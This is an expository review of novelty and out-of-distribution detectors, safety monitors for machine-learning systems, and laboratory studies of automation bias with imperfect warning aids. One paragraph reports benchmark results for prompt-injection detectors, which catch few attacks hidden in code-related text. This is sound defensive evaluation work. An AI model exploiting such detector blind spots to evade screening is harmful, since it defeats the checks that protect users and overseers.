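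Li and colleagues showed how the Mahalanobis distance score can fail. They trained a network to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photographs of dogs. The training task did not require the network to learn what separates cats from dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence scores can fail in the same way. A small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks.

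A three-category network is a weak test case because its task requires little knowledge of animals. Li and colleagues also tested 14 larger networks on three collections of novel images. When the threshold on the maximum softmax probability was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted an average of 66.5% of the novel ones.

A detector that flags low confidence in a label instead of novelty can still be useful, because low confidence is a more direct sign that the model is wrong. An ambiguous image of a familiar object may well deserve a second look. But such a detector doesn't help when the network confidently calls a dog a truck and neither low confidence nor novelty triggers a warning.

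### Two sources of error

Li and colleagues divide much of the distance score's error into two parts. The first comes from *indistinguishable features*, which don't separate familiar images from novel ones. To measure it, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both groups, which a real detector's developers could not do, and attributed the classifier's remaining errors to this cause. They call this error irreducible, but their classifier could only draw straight boundaries, and a more flexible one might have separated some of the remaining images.

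The second part comes from *irrelevant features*. The network may have learned features that would reveal a novel image, but the distance formula combines them with many others that don't help. When the researchers used examples of the novel images to choose the most informative combinations of features, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The choice did not carry over to other kinds of novelty. The 32 combinations that worked best for photographs of unfamiliar objects made the detector worse on textures and on a collection of wildlife photographs.

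The usual remedies reduce these errors without removing them:

- **Larger models.** A bigger network trained on more varied data learns more features, and detection usually improves. Li and colleagues recommend such training to anyone who uses these methods. But even their largest model, trained on images from across the internet, had over 5% error from indistinguishable features on the hardest comparison. More features also do not show developers which ones will matter.
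- **Ensembles.** Engineers can train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. The networks disagree about which known label is right, and they disagree less as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data they would stop disagreeing, even though novel inputs would still exist. Using a related technique, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training set grew.
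- **Training on sample outliers.** Developers can show the network examples of novel inputs and train it to be uncertain about them. This improved detection on most of the collections of new categories that Li and colleagues tried, but not on handwritten digits. It also cut the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories whose images looked different, such as noisy or blurred photographs.

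Adding an explicit "other" category has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans into "other", but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### When novel inputs look more likely than familiar ones

A *generative model* seems to avoid these problems because it learns what the data look like. Many such models assign each input a *likelihood*, a number that should be high where training examples are dense. A detector could flag any input with a low likelihood.

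Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that likelihood can fail badly as a test for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of subjects such as dogs and trucks, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (its pixels' colour values), so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit doubles the likelihood. Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

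*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a later test of Glow in which the AUROC for house numbers was 0.064, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score does not work in general, because the effect does not occur in both directions. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained the model on house numbers, CIFAR-10 images did not get higher likelihoods than the house numbers.

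Researchers disagree about the cause. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the novel images are simpler than the training images. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed that the region of highest likelihood may contain almost no real examples. For instance, in a bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the likelihood peaks at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away from it. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flagged inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood, and caught several of the difficult cases. Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation and attribute the problem to errors in the models' estimates. Li and colleagues object that typicality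 depends on what one measures. If one measures the average of the 3,072 numbers, the centre looks typical.

Better density estimates would not guarantee detection. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that likelihood depends on how the data is recorded. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is the same everywhere, so 0.1 and 0.9 look equally normal. If a technician records the square of the measurement instead, the density for an object that measured 0.1 becomes nine times the density for one that measured 0.9, although the objects haven't changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change in how the data is recorded can give the points almost any ranking.

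Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a missing likelihood. Whether an input is more likely to be novel than familiar depends on the ratio of its likelihood under the novel source to its likelihood under the familiar source, but a model of familiar data provides only the second. Rescaling the data doesn't change this ratio. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that using the ratio is a principled method, not just a patch for a flawed score. But it requires a stand-in for the novel source, so developers still have to assume what novel inputs will look like.

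The reversal is also much less common outside images. Kim and colleagues tested a likelihood detector on 47 sets of tabular data, such as industrial or financial records, and rarely found it. The detector's average AUROC was 0.86, the best of the 14 methods compared. The researchers attribute the difference to table records having far fewer numbers than images, with usually under 100 per record, and weaker links between those numbers. Their definition of a reversal is fairly strict because it requires most rival methods to do clearly better. On one dataset the detector scored below 0.5, but they did not count this as a reversal because most rivals did too.

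### How far the argument reaches

The impossibility theorems concern guarantees that must hold for every permitted novel source, including ones that seem designed to defeat the detector. They don't imply that a particular detector will fail on the inputs a particular hospital receives. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between familiar and novel inputs, and because the cases that arise are closer to the average case than to the worst case. This is plausible, but they leave testing it to future work.

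If developers can specify the novelty they are worried about and collect examples of it, they no longer face the problem that the theorems describe. They can train an ordinary classifier to separate those examples from familiar inputs, as Zamzmi and colleagues did with wrongly sliced CT images, and the usual guarantees apply to further inputs from the same sources. But as the example of the hamsters and mice shows, success of this kind might reveal little about how well the classifier would detect other kinds of novelty.

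A detector's sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of novelty. A hospital can measure it for knee X-rays or for children's chest X-rays, and then calculate how much the absence of a warning should lower the probability of each. It cannot do this for a kind of input that nobody anticipated, because it has no measured sensitivity to use. The absence of a warning might then lower the probability of novelty a great deal or not at all. It could even raise that probability slightly, as it would for a house number scored by a model trained on CIFAR-10, because that detector flags familiar images more often than novel ones.

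## Benchmark tests of novelty detectors across environments

Developers often choose a novelty detector by its results on a benchmark, a public collection of familiar and novel inputs, and then use it on very different data. Several recent studies tested whether detectors that do well in one environment also do well in others, and for images they often don't.

*SABRE* compared nine detectors on photographs and on microscope images of bowel tissue. All nine used the same image model, CLIP, which matches pictures with text descriptions. In the photograph tests, the familiar images came from 100 ImageNet categories and the novel ones from other collections, such as iNaturalist's pictures of plants and animals. In the main tissue test, five kinds of tissue, including fat, muscle and tumour, counted as familiar, and three held-back kinds counted as novel.

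The energy score, which combines the raw scores of all the categories, was the best detector on iNaturalist, with an AUROC of 0.985, but it fell to 0.436 on tissue. The maximum softmax probability fell from 0.879 to 0.299, and MCM, which applies the same idea to how well an image matches each category's name, fell from 0.977 to 0.312. An AUROC of 0.299 means that the familiar tissue got the higher novelty score in about 70% of random pairs of one familiar and one novel image. The Mahalanobis distance was good but not outstanding on iNaturalist, at 0.931, and was the best of the nine detectors on tissue, at 0.796.

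The reversal was not uniform. On the same kinds of tissue from other hospitals and scanners, the energy score recovered to 0.677, while the maximum softmax probability stayed at 0.349. On stomach tissue from an unrelated source, none of the nine detectors scored above 0.542. Using an image model trained on biomedical images improved every detector on the main tissue test, but the confidence scores were still the weakest.

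*SABRE* also tests a remedy: measuring each detector on a small labelled sample from the new environment. A detector with an AUROC of *A* on that sample gets a weight of 2*A* − 1, or zero if *A* is 0.5 or less, which removes the reversed detectors. Averaging all nine detectors equally gave an AUROC of 0.686, and the weights raised it to 0.787. The full system adds three language-model agents, one of which picks the detectors to run on each image. Picking them at random with the same weights worked just as well (0.766 against 0.763), so the improvement came from the labelled sample. As few as 50 labelled images were enough. However, the sample contained the same three kinds of novel tissue as the test, so a hospital could use the method only for kinds of novelty it already had examples of.

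### Why the best detector changes

In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors with 17 collections of familiar images, from bird photographs to satellite pictures and line drawings. They set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, then counted the novel images it missed. The table shows some miss rates for four of the detectors. MaxLogit uses the largest raw score without converting it to a share. NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of unrelated dictionary words.

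| Familiar images | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite pictures | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits | 24% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
| Average of 16 collections | 51% | 56% | 35% | 37% |
| Worst of 16 collections | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |

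Each of the seven detectors missed more than 80% of novel images in at least one collection. Some of those misses may be harmless, because in many of the tests, "novel" images could belong to familiar categories. On five stricter tests, MaxLogit's worst miss rate fell to 73%, but the worst rates for MCM, NegLabel and the Mahalanobis distance were still 82%, 89% and 97%, respectively.

The best detector also depends on the image model. De la Jara and colleagues replaced CLIP with two other models but kept the same images. Among five detectors that need only the category names, the best one changed in 7 of 13 deployment units, their term for a set of familiar images with its tests. Few of these changes were between detectors that performed about equally well. A team that upgrades its image model may therefore need a different detector even if its inputs stay the same.

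De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by separating two kinds of evidence. *Level* is how strongly the image matches its best category, and *sharpness* is how far that match stands out from the others. A softmax share reflects only sharpness. In the earlier example, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 gave a largest share of 94%, and scores of 14, 11 and 10 give the same share, although every match is much stronger. MaxLogit keeps the level. On the bird photographs, level separates familiar from novel images almost perfectly, so MaxLogit does well, while MCM discards the useful evidence. On ImageNet, sharpness is more useful. Even familiar satellite pictures match none of the category names sharply, so MCM has almost no useful evidence for them.

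NegLabel instead depends on whether its dictionary words describe the novel images. They describe them fairly well when the familiar dataset is ImageNet and badly when it is handwritten digits. The method for choosing the words is supposed to adapt to the familiar categories, but about 90% of the words it picked were the same each time.

Because different environments may need different evidence, De la Jara and colleagues built a detector that checks several kinds and warns when any one of them looks unusual. Adding it to MCM cut the average miss rate on the five stricter tests from 43% to 31%. With each of the other two image models, it also lowered the average, but it made MCM worse in five of the ten individual tests. An extra check helps only where it carries information. Elsewhere it adds false alarms, which force a looser threshold.

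The energy score performed best on photographs in *SABRE*, but it missed 97% of novel images in tests by De la Jara and colleagues when ImageNet was the familiar dataset. The two studies used different novel images. They also calculated the energy score from different raw scores, which *SABRE* took from a layer trained on the familiar images and De la Jara and colleagues took from matches between images and category names. A benchmark result therefore applies only to the version tested, and a developer who reads only the detector's name could easily choose the wrong implementation.

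The benchmarks also contain mistakes. Places, a collection that researchers have long used as novel images for ImageNet, includes a photograph of an igloo that is also in ImageNet, so a detector that correctly accepts it as familiar is marked as having missed a novel image. De la Jara and colleagues also measured how similar each supposedly novel image was to its nearest neighbour in ImageNet. Depending on the collection, between 94% and 99% of these images passed a threshold that admits 95% of ImageNet's own images.

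### Artefacts that do not resemble the target

An artefact is something in an image that has nothing to do with what the model is judging, such as a pen mark beside a mole. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that small artefacts are often harder to detect when they look more out of place. They trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on about 25,000 images with no ink, rulers or colour charts, then ran 40 detectors on images with ink or colour charts. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink.

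The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many of them failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the game.

Detectors that use a network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the artefact's colour differed from the lesion's, while those that use the network's confidence lost an average of 1.5. A few detectors showed no loss. The researchers left out colour charts that covered more than 10% of the image, because detectors found those easily whatever their colour.

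Anthony and colleagues tested whether the difference came from the colour or from some other feature of the photographs. Clinics that use black markings, for example, might also have cameras that produce more ordinary-looking pictures. In the images with colour charts, the researchers turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion, keeping the texture and the rest of the photograph. Almost every detector did better on the charts that were now lesion-coloured. If some other feature of the photographs had been responsible, the charts that started out red would have stayed easier to detect.

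A second experiment, which changed the target but not the artefact, showed that detection depended on what the networks had been trained to recognise. The researchers trained networks to identify enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, and then added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the heart in every training image and retrained the networks, the score detected dark squares more easily.

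The Mahalanobis formula is probably the cause, because it discounts differences in features that normally vary a lot. Colour varies a lot among skin lesions, so a large difference in colour adds little to the distance. The network's most variable feature combinations did tend to be the most sensitive to the artefact's colour, though the correlation was moderate (0.47).

Varying the colours at random during training did not reliably help, and the stronger setting lowered accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 points. Removing the five most colour-sensitive combinations of features narrowed the gap for several detectors, and a correction derived from colour charts also worked on ink. This is more encouraging than most results in the field, but finding the combinations required examples of artefacts in many colours.

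### Detecting novelty and detecting errors

Poorly detected ink still reduced the skin classifier's accuracy, by 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 for black. Across all the ink colours, the loss of accuracy correlated only weakly (0.39) with how well the Mahalanobis score detected the ink. How well a detector finds novelty is therefore a poor guide to whether it catches the novelty that causes mistakes.

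Two of the same researchers, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), had already compared the two tasks in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They scored 16 detectors on separating novel images from familiar ones and on separating wrong diagnoses from right ones. They trained networks on skin images without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. The novel images were 250 skin images with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations.

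| AUROC with one type of network | Rulers: novelty | Rulers: errors | Annotations: novelty | Annotations: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers combined | 0.807 | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.539 |
| DICE | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.580 | 0.709 |

On the skin images, the maximum softmax probability was no better than guessing at detecting rulers but slightly better than the Mahalanobis method at detecting wrong diagnoses. The contrast was much sharper on the ultrasound images. DICE, a confidence score that the researchers tuned using the novel images, was the best at detecting errors on both sets of images. None of the methods detected errors well, and an AUROC of 0.709 would leave a hospital with many missed errors or many false alarms.

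To see why results differed between the tasks, Anthony and Kamnitsas erased each ruler and annotation by covering it with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. Comparing the two versions showed that an artefact can make a network more confident, for example because it resembles a pattern associated with one diagnosis in the training images. A confidence score will not flag such an image. Some other diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present. When the researchers discarded low-confidence answers, images with such diagnoses made up a larger share of the remaining novel images.

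That is a problem for the advice Guérin and colleagues had given two years earlier, to judge detectors purely by the errors they catch. By that standard, a diagnosis that is right because of a ruler counts as a success, but it may go wrong in a clinic that uses rulers differently. Using the Mahalanobis and confidence scores together left predictions that were more accurate and less affected by artefacts. It also discarded more images than either score alone, which a person then has to read.

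### Retraining the system that the detector watches

A detector's sensitivity can also change when the detector and the environment stay the same. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car using a camera, and a separate safety monitor used laser measurements to detect impending collisions and brake. The monitor looked for hazards rather than novelty, but like a novelty detector, it was meant to catch the main system's errors.

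The researchers saved the driving network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 trips without the monitor. They then replayed every crash with the monitor's brakes enabled for the last two seconds. The monitor's sensitivity is the share of crashes it prevented. The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth.

| | Normal traffic: version 2 | Normal traffic: version 5 | Twice as many vehicles: version 2 | Twice as many vehicles: version 5 |
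|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Further training made the network a safer driver but made the network and monitor together less safe. In heavier traffic, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor was good at catching, and a larger share of the remaining hazards were too hard for the monitor to catch. The monitor's false alarm rate hardly changed, so tracking that rate would not have revealed the problem.

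Using the monitor's sensitivity measured with version 2 to predict version 5's crash rate would have given 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over four levels of traffic. The true figure was 0.174. The usual shortcut of testing the two parts separately and multiplying the results fails for the same reason that a person's miss rate can't simply be multiplied by a detector's.

The car in this experiment was crude and crashed far more often than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can happen. Every version was safer with the monitor than without it. With the monitor, version 5 was also safer than version 1, so training did not reduce safety overall. But companies retrain their models often, and this result is a reason to retest the monitor with each new version.

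### Strong results in simulated control

Detectors can do much better when developers know roughly which faults to expect. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, a walking humanoid and a video game. In each environment, the researchers trained ten control programs by trial and error, then introduced faults such as noisy sensors or a stuck actuator partway through a run.

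Their own detector, ACTI, learns how the simulated machine normally moves. One model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and another works backwards. ACTI compares how well the two predictions fit what happened, and its score rises when the result is unusual for that moment in the run. Its average AUROC was 0.958, against 0.917 for the best earlier method that predicts the machine's motion. Unlike the image detectors, it stayed near the top in every environment, ranking first in five and second in the other, and its lowest AUROC was 0.909. Mittag and colleagues nevertheless recommend a simpler version without the backward model, because it separated faults from normal behavior about as well and gave warnings sooner.

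The test method makes these figures more convincing. Many novelty scores drift upwards during a run even when nothing is wrong, so a detector can seem to find a fault merely because the fault comes late. When the researchers labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI, appeared to detect a fault. They therefore compared each score with the score at the same moment in a matching fault-free run. In an earlier study with the same set of tests, this correction lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. The researchers also set the severity of each fault before running any detector.

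The average leaves out some of the hardest faults. It covers only the four faults, out of nine candidates, that met the researchers' conditions in all six environments. Delayed sensor readings met them in only two environments, where ACTI's AUROC was about 0.68. A slightly old reading looks normal by itself. Another fault weakened the machine's response to one action, and in one environment no detector scored above 0.65 on it. Mittag and colleagues report these results separately, but a reader who looked only at the average would miss them.

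### What an average AUROC hides

The detector with the higher AUROC may not be better at the threshold that a hospital or factory uses. In the control tests, PEDM, the earlier method, had a higher AUROC (0.917) than DEXTER (0.905). But with thresholds set to catch 95% of the faulty moments, PEDM raised false alarms at 22.0% of normal moments and DEXTER at 20.6%. AUROC also doesn't measure delay. At the thresholds the researchers used, PEDM's first warning came after about 12 time steps and DEXTER's after about 46. This difference could matter far more to an operator than either difference in accuracy.

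Rare kinds of novelty barely affect a detector's overall AUROC. Suppose 95% of the novel images in a test are of a kind that the detector separates from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.98. The other 5% are of a kind that it usually scores as less novel than familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.30. The overall AUROC is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.946. The detector looks excellent, even though it does worse than chance on the rare kind. If the test contains none of the rare kind, the AUROC is 0.98 and the results don't show the problem at all.

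An average over the environments in a test can hide a failure in one of them. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors that screen text for instructions meant to hijack a language model on four specialised subjects, using 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks for each. One detector, based on the small language model DistilBERT, caught at least 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial text but only 43.5% in text about computer code. Its false alarm rate for code was just 2.9%. Its overall score on the four subjects, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was still 0.889 out of 1.

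The number of warnings would not reveal the failure either. Suppose a company moves this detector from financial text, where it caught every attack and had a false alarm rate of 1.0%, to code. If 1% of 10,000 texts are attacks, the detector gives about 199 warnings on the financial texts and about 331 on the code. Staff who saw two-thirds more warnings might well conclude that the detector had become more sensitive, when it was now missing 56 or 57 of every 100 attacks. The 43.5% detection rate on code is an average of five training runs that varied widely, so a company that trained the detector once could get a considerably higher or lower rate.

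For image detectors, De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst environment alongside the average and retesting whenever the familiar images or the image model changes. Detectors can rank differently on the two measures. In their tests, the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average miss rate, at 35%, but a worst case of 96%, while NegLabel averaged 37% with a worst case of 89%. Neither would be acceptable in its worst environment. A buyer who knows where the detector will be used should give its result in that environment more weight than the average or the worst case.

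## Laboratory experiments with imperfect warning aids

The running example used assumed miss rates of 20% for people working alone and 60% for problems that a detector doesn't flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the actual difference by giving people the same events with and without an aid. Skitka describes the experiment in the final report to NASA.

### One hundred events, six of them unannounced

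Eighty students worked alone on a simplified flight task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a drifting circle, which took most of their attention. They also watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the matching button within ten seconds. When three gauges entered the red at once, they pressed a reset button, and when the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they pressed a button that stood for a radio call. There were 100 of these events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

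Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions. It handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters warned these students that the monitor could miss events or give faulty information, but said that the other instruments were always accurate. When asked afterwards, all of these students remembered that the other instruments were accurate.

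The students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for those without it. The scoring was lenient, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event. The students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. One of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of them, and nine followed all six.

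Even so, the students with the monitor did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the monitor handled properly, but lost about two on the silent events and four on the wrong instructions.

On these averages, each correct announcement added about 0.13 of a correct response, and each silence took away about 0.38. If silence had been the monitor's only fault, it would have done net harm at a sensitivity below roughly 75%. This calculation assumes that students would have behaved the same way with a worse monitor, and it ignores the more lenient scoring of the silent events. Still, the result is close to an estimate by Wickens and Dixon, cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, that an aid can do more harm than good once its reliability falls below 70–75%.

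### What the students believed about the monitor

On average, the students thought the monitor was less reliable than it was, so overestimating it does not readily explain the misses. They estimated that it had announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes such underestimates as common and suggests that people give automation's errors a lot of weight because they expect it to be perfect. By the students' estimates, nearly one event in five would go unannounced, which was a good reason to keep watching the gauges. However, they gave these estimates at the end and may have rated the monitor more highly earlier on.

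Students who agreed that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer, according to the report's table of correlations, although the accompanying text says the opposite. The correlations don't establish what caused what. For instance, a student who never noticed an event the monitor missed could not count it against the monitor.

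The students with the monitor did not seem to be saving their effort for steering with the joystick. They did not steer significantly better than those without it, and they found the experiment just as difficult and reported trying just as hard.

### Adding a second person

In another experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. On average, the 96 crews, solo and paired, missed 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

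If the members of a pair had watched independently, an overall average of 1.85 misses would have meant about 2.6 for people working alone and 1.1 for pairs, a gap that would probably have been visible among 96 crews. Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, and cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as people working alone. The arithmetic may have contributed just as much. A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center found the same kinds of error in two-person crews of pilots, but had no pilots working alone for comparison.

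The students' experiment also tested training and on-screen reminders, none of which reduced omission errors.

### Attention as the explanation

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains both problems mainly by attention. When several tasks compete, people attend less to whatever the automation already covers. This can cause omission errors, when they overlook a gauge that would have revealed an event the automation missed, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it. The review concludes that automation bias, like complacency, affects experts too, that it occurs in teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Training did reduce commission errors in Skitka's crew experiment, however, when it included a lesson about the two kinds of error.

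The best way to test this explanation is to record what people look at. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. The readings needed to check a diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, so the software could log every check. In two earlier studies with a similar task, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other accepted a wrong diagnosis. Those participants had generally not been checking the aid's diagnoses properly, and people checked even less if they had never seen the aid fail.

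A minority accepted the wrong diagnosis after checking everything they needed to. Withdrawn attention can't fully explain this. Manzey and colleagues propose that some people notice the contradictory reading but decide to trust the aid anyway, while others look at the reading without taking it in.

Competition between tasks may not be necessary either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in computer-aided pathology, notes that researchers have also observed the bias in people doing a single task, and that the evidence on time pressure is mixed. It suggests that the difficulty of checking the aid's output may also matter. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) similarly links the bias more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks. But difficulty can't fully explain the bias, because Skitka's students only had to glance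 at a gauge or a map to find unannounced events, and they still missed 41% of them.

### How misses and false alarms change behaviour

When a warning aid gives more false alarms, people should comply less with its warnings but rely on the absence of a warning as much as before. More misses should reduce that reliance without changing compliance.

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer first suggested that compliance and reliance might be separate. Students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator whose validity varied. The students partly adjusted to the indicator's validity but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment.

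Dixon and Wickens then tested the idea with pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots followed a route, searched for targets and monitored four gauges with the help of an alarm. More misses affected only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to affect both responses, but the measurements were too imprecise to be conclusive. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with eye tracking. Frequent false alarms made pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, an effect one would expect from frequent misses.

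*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while they monitored a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of mistake to expect.

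| | No aid | Perfect aid | Frequent false alarms | Frequent misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm (lower is better) | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

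The paper's text gives the tracking errors of 131 and 98 the other way round, but that would contradict its statement that the perfect aid seemed to help.

The group whose aid often missed failures responded to alarms as quickly as the group with the perfect aid, so misses did not reduce compliance. These students tracked the target less well, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, but they caught 95% of the failures that their aid missed, compared with only 59% for Skitka's students. The most likely reason is that Skitka's monitor missed just 6% of events, while this aid missed 80% of failures, too many for anyone to rely on it. The participants also earned performance bonuses and got feedback after every trial, which may have kept them alert. But if the difference in miss rates is the main reason, omission errors are mainly a problem with good detectors, because people stop relying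 on bad ones.

False alarms harmed performance more. Students whose aid gave many false alarms took over four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as those with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also had the worst tracking error, even though the researchers measured it before any alarm had sounded. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, but the false alarms had made them rely less on the aid's silence.

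Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so lower people's opinion of the aid as a whole. The students may instead have been preparing for the next alarm, since their aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and it made sense to look at the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues consider this too, but note that preparation should have made responses faster, not slower. With only seven or eight people in each group, the difference in tracking between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

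Each faulty aid in these experiments made almost exclusively one kind of mistake, which is unrealistic. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested aids that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, a red cue indicated that the digit was there or a green cue indicated that it wasn't. The researchers kept one cue 90% accurate and made the other either 75% or 95% accurate.

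The accuracy of the green cue did not significantly affect how students responded to the red one. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, students gave the green cue no weight, although it was right 90% of the time. They did use it when 95% of red cues were correct. Both cues were equally visible and students got feedback after every trial, so the explanation can't simply be that false alarms are easier to see than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about an aid makes them stop trusting its all-clear.

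These students relied on the cues too little, the opposite of automation bias. In the groups with the most accurate cues, students would have achieved a *d′* of 3.03 by always following the cues, but they achieved only 2.05 in the first block of trials with cues and 2.39 in the second.

### The "cry wolf" effect

In the "cry wolf" effect, people respond more slowly to warnings, or ignore them, after too many false alarms. Warning people early causes some of these false alarms. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* explains that an early alert gives a driver more time to prepare but also leaves more time for the danger to disappear, which would make the alert a false alarm.

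The effect can also protect people from omission errors. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator study in which a warning system with false alarms had benefits over a perfect one. Drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a critical event.

With a sensitive detector, false alarms usually do more harm than good. They may keep people watchful, which lowers *q*, the share of unflagged problems that people miss. But they may also lead people to dismiss real warnings, which raises *f*, the share of flagged problems that people miss. At a sensitivity of 90%, a rise of one percentage point in *f* cancels out a fall of nine points in *q*.

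### Recent studies and null results

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in all. Most found automation bias, but three did not. In one of those three, participants making decisions about teachers' contracts followed an algorithm's advice more readily when it matched their stereotypes about ethnic minorities. The review's search terms included "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which may have favoured studies that found an effect.

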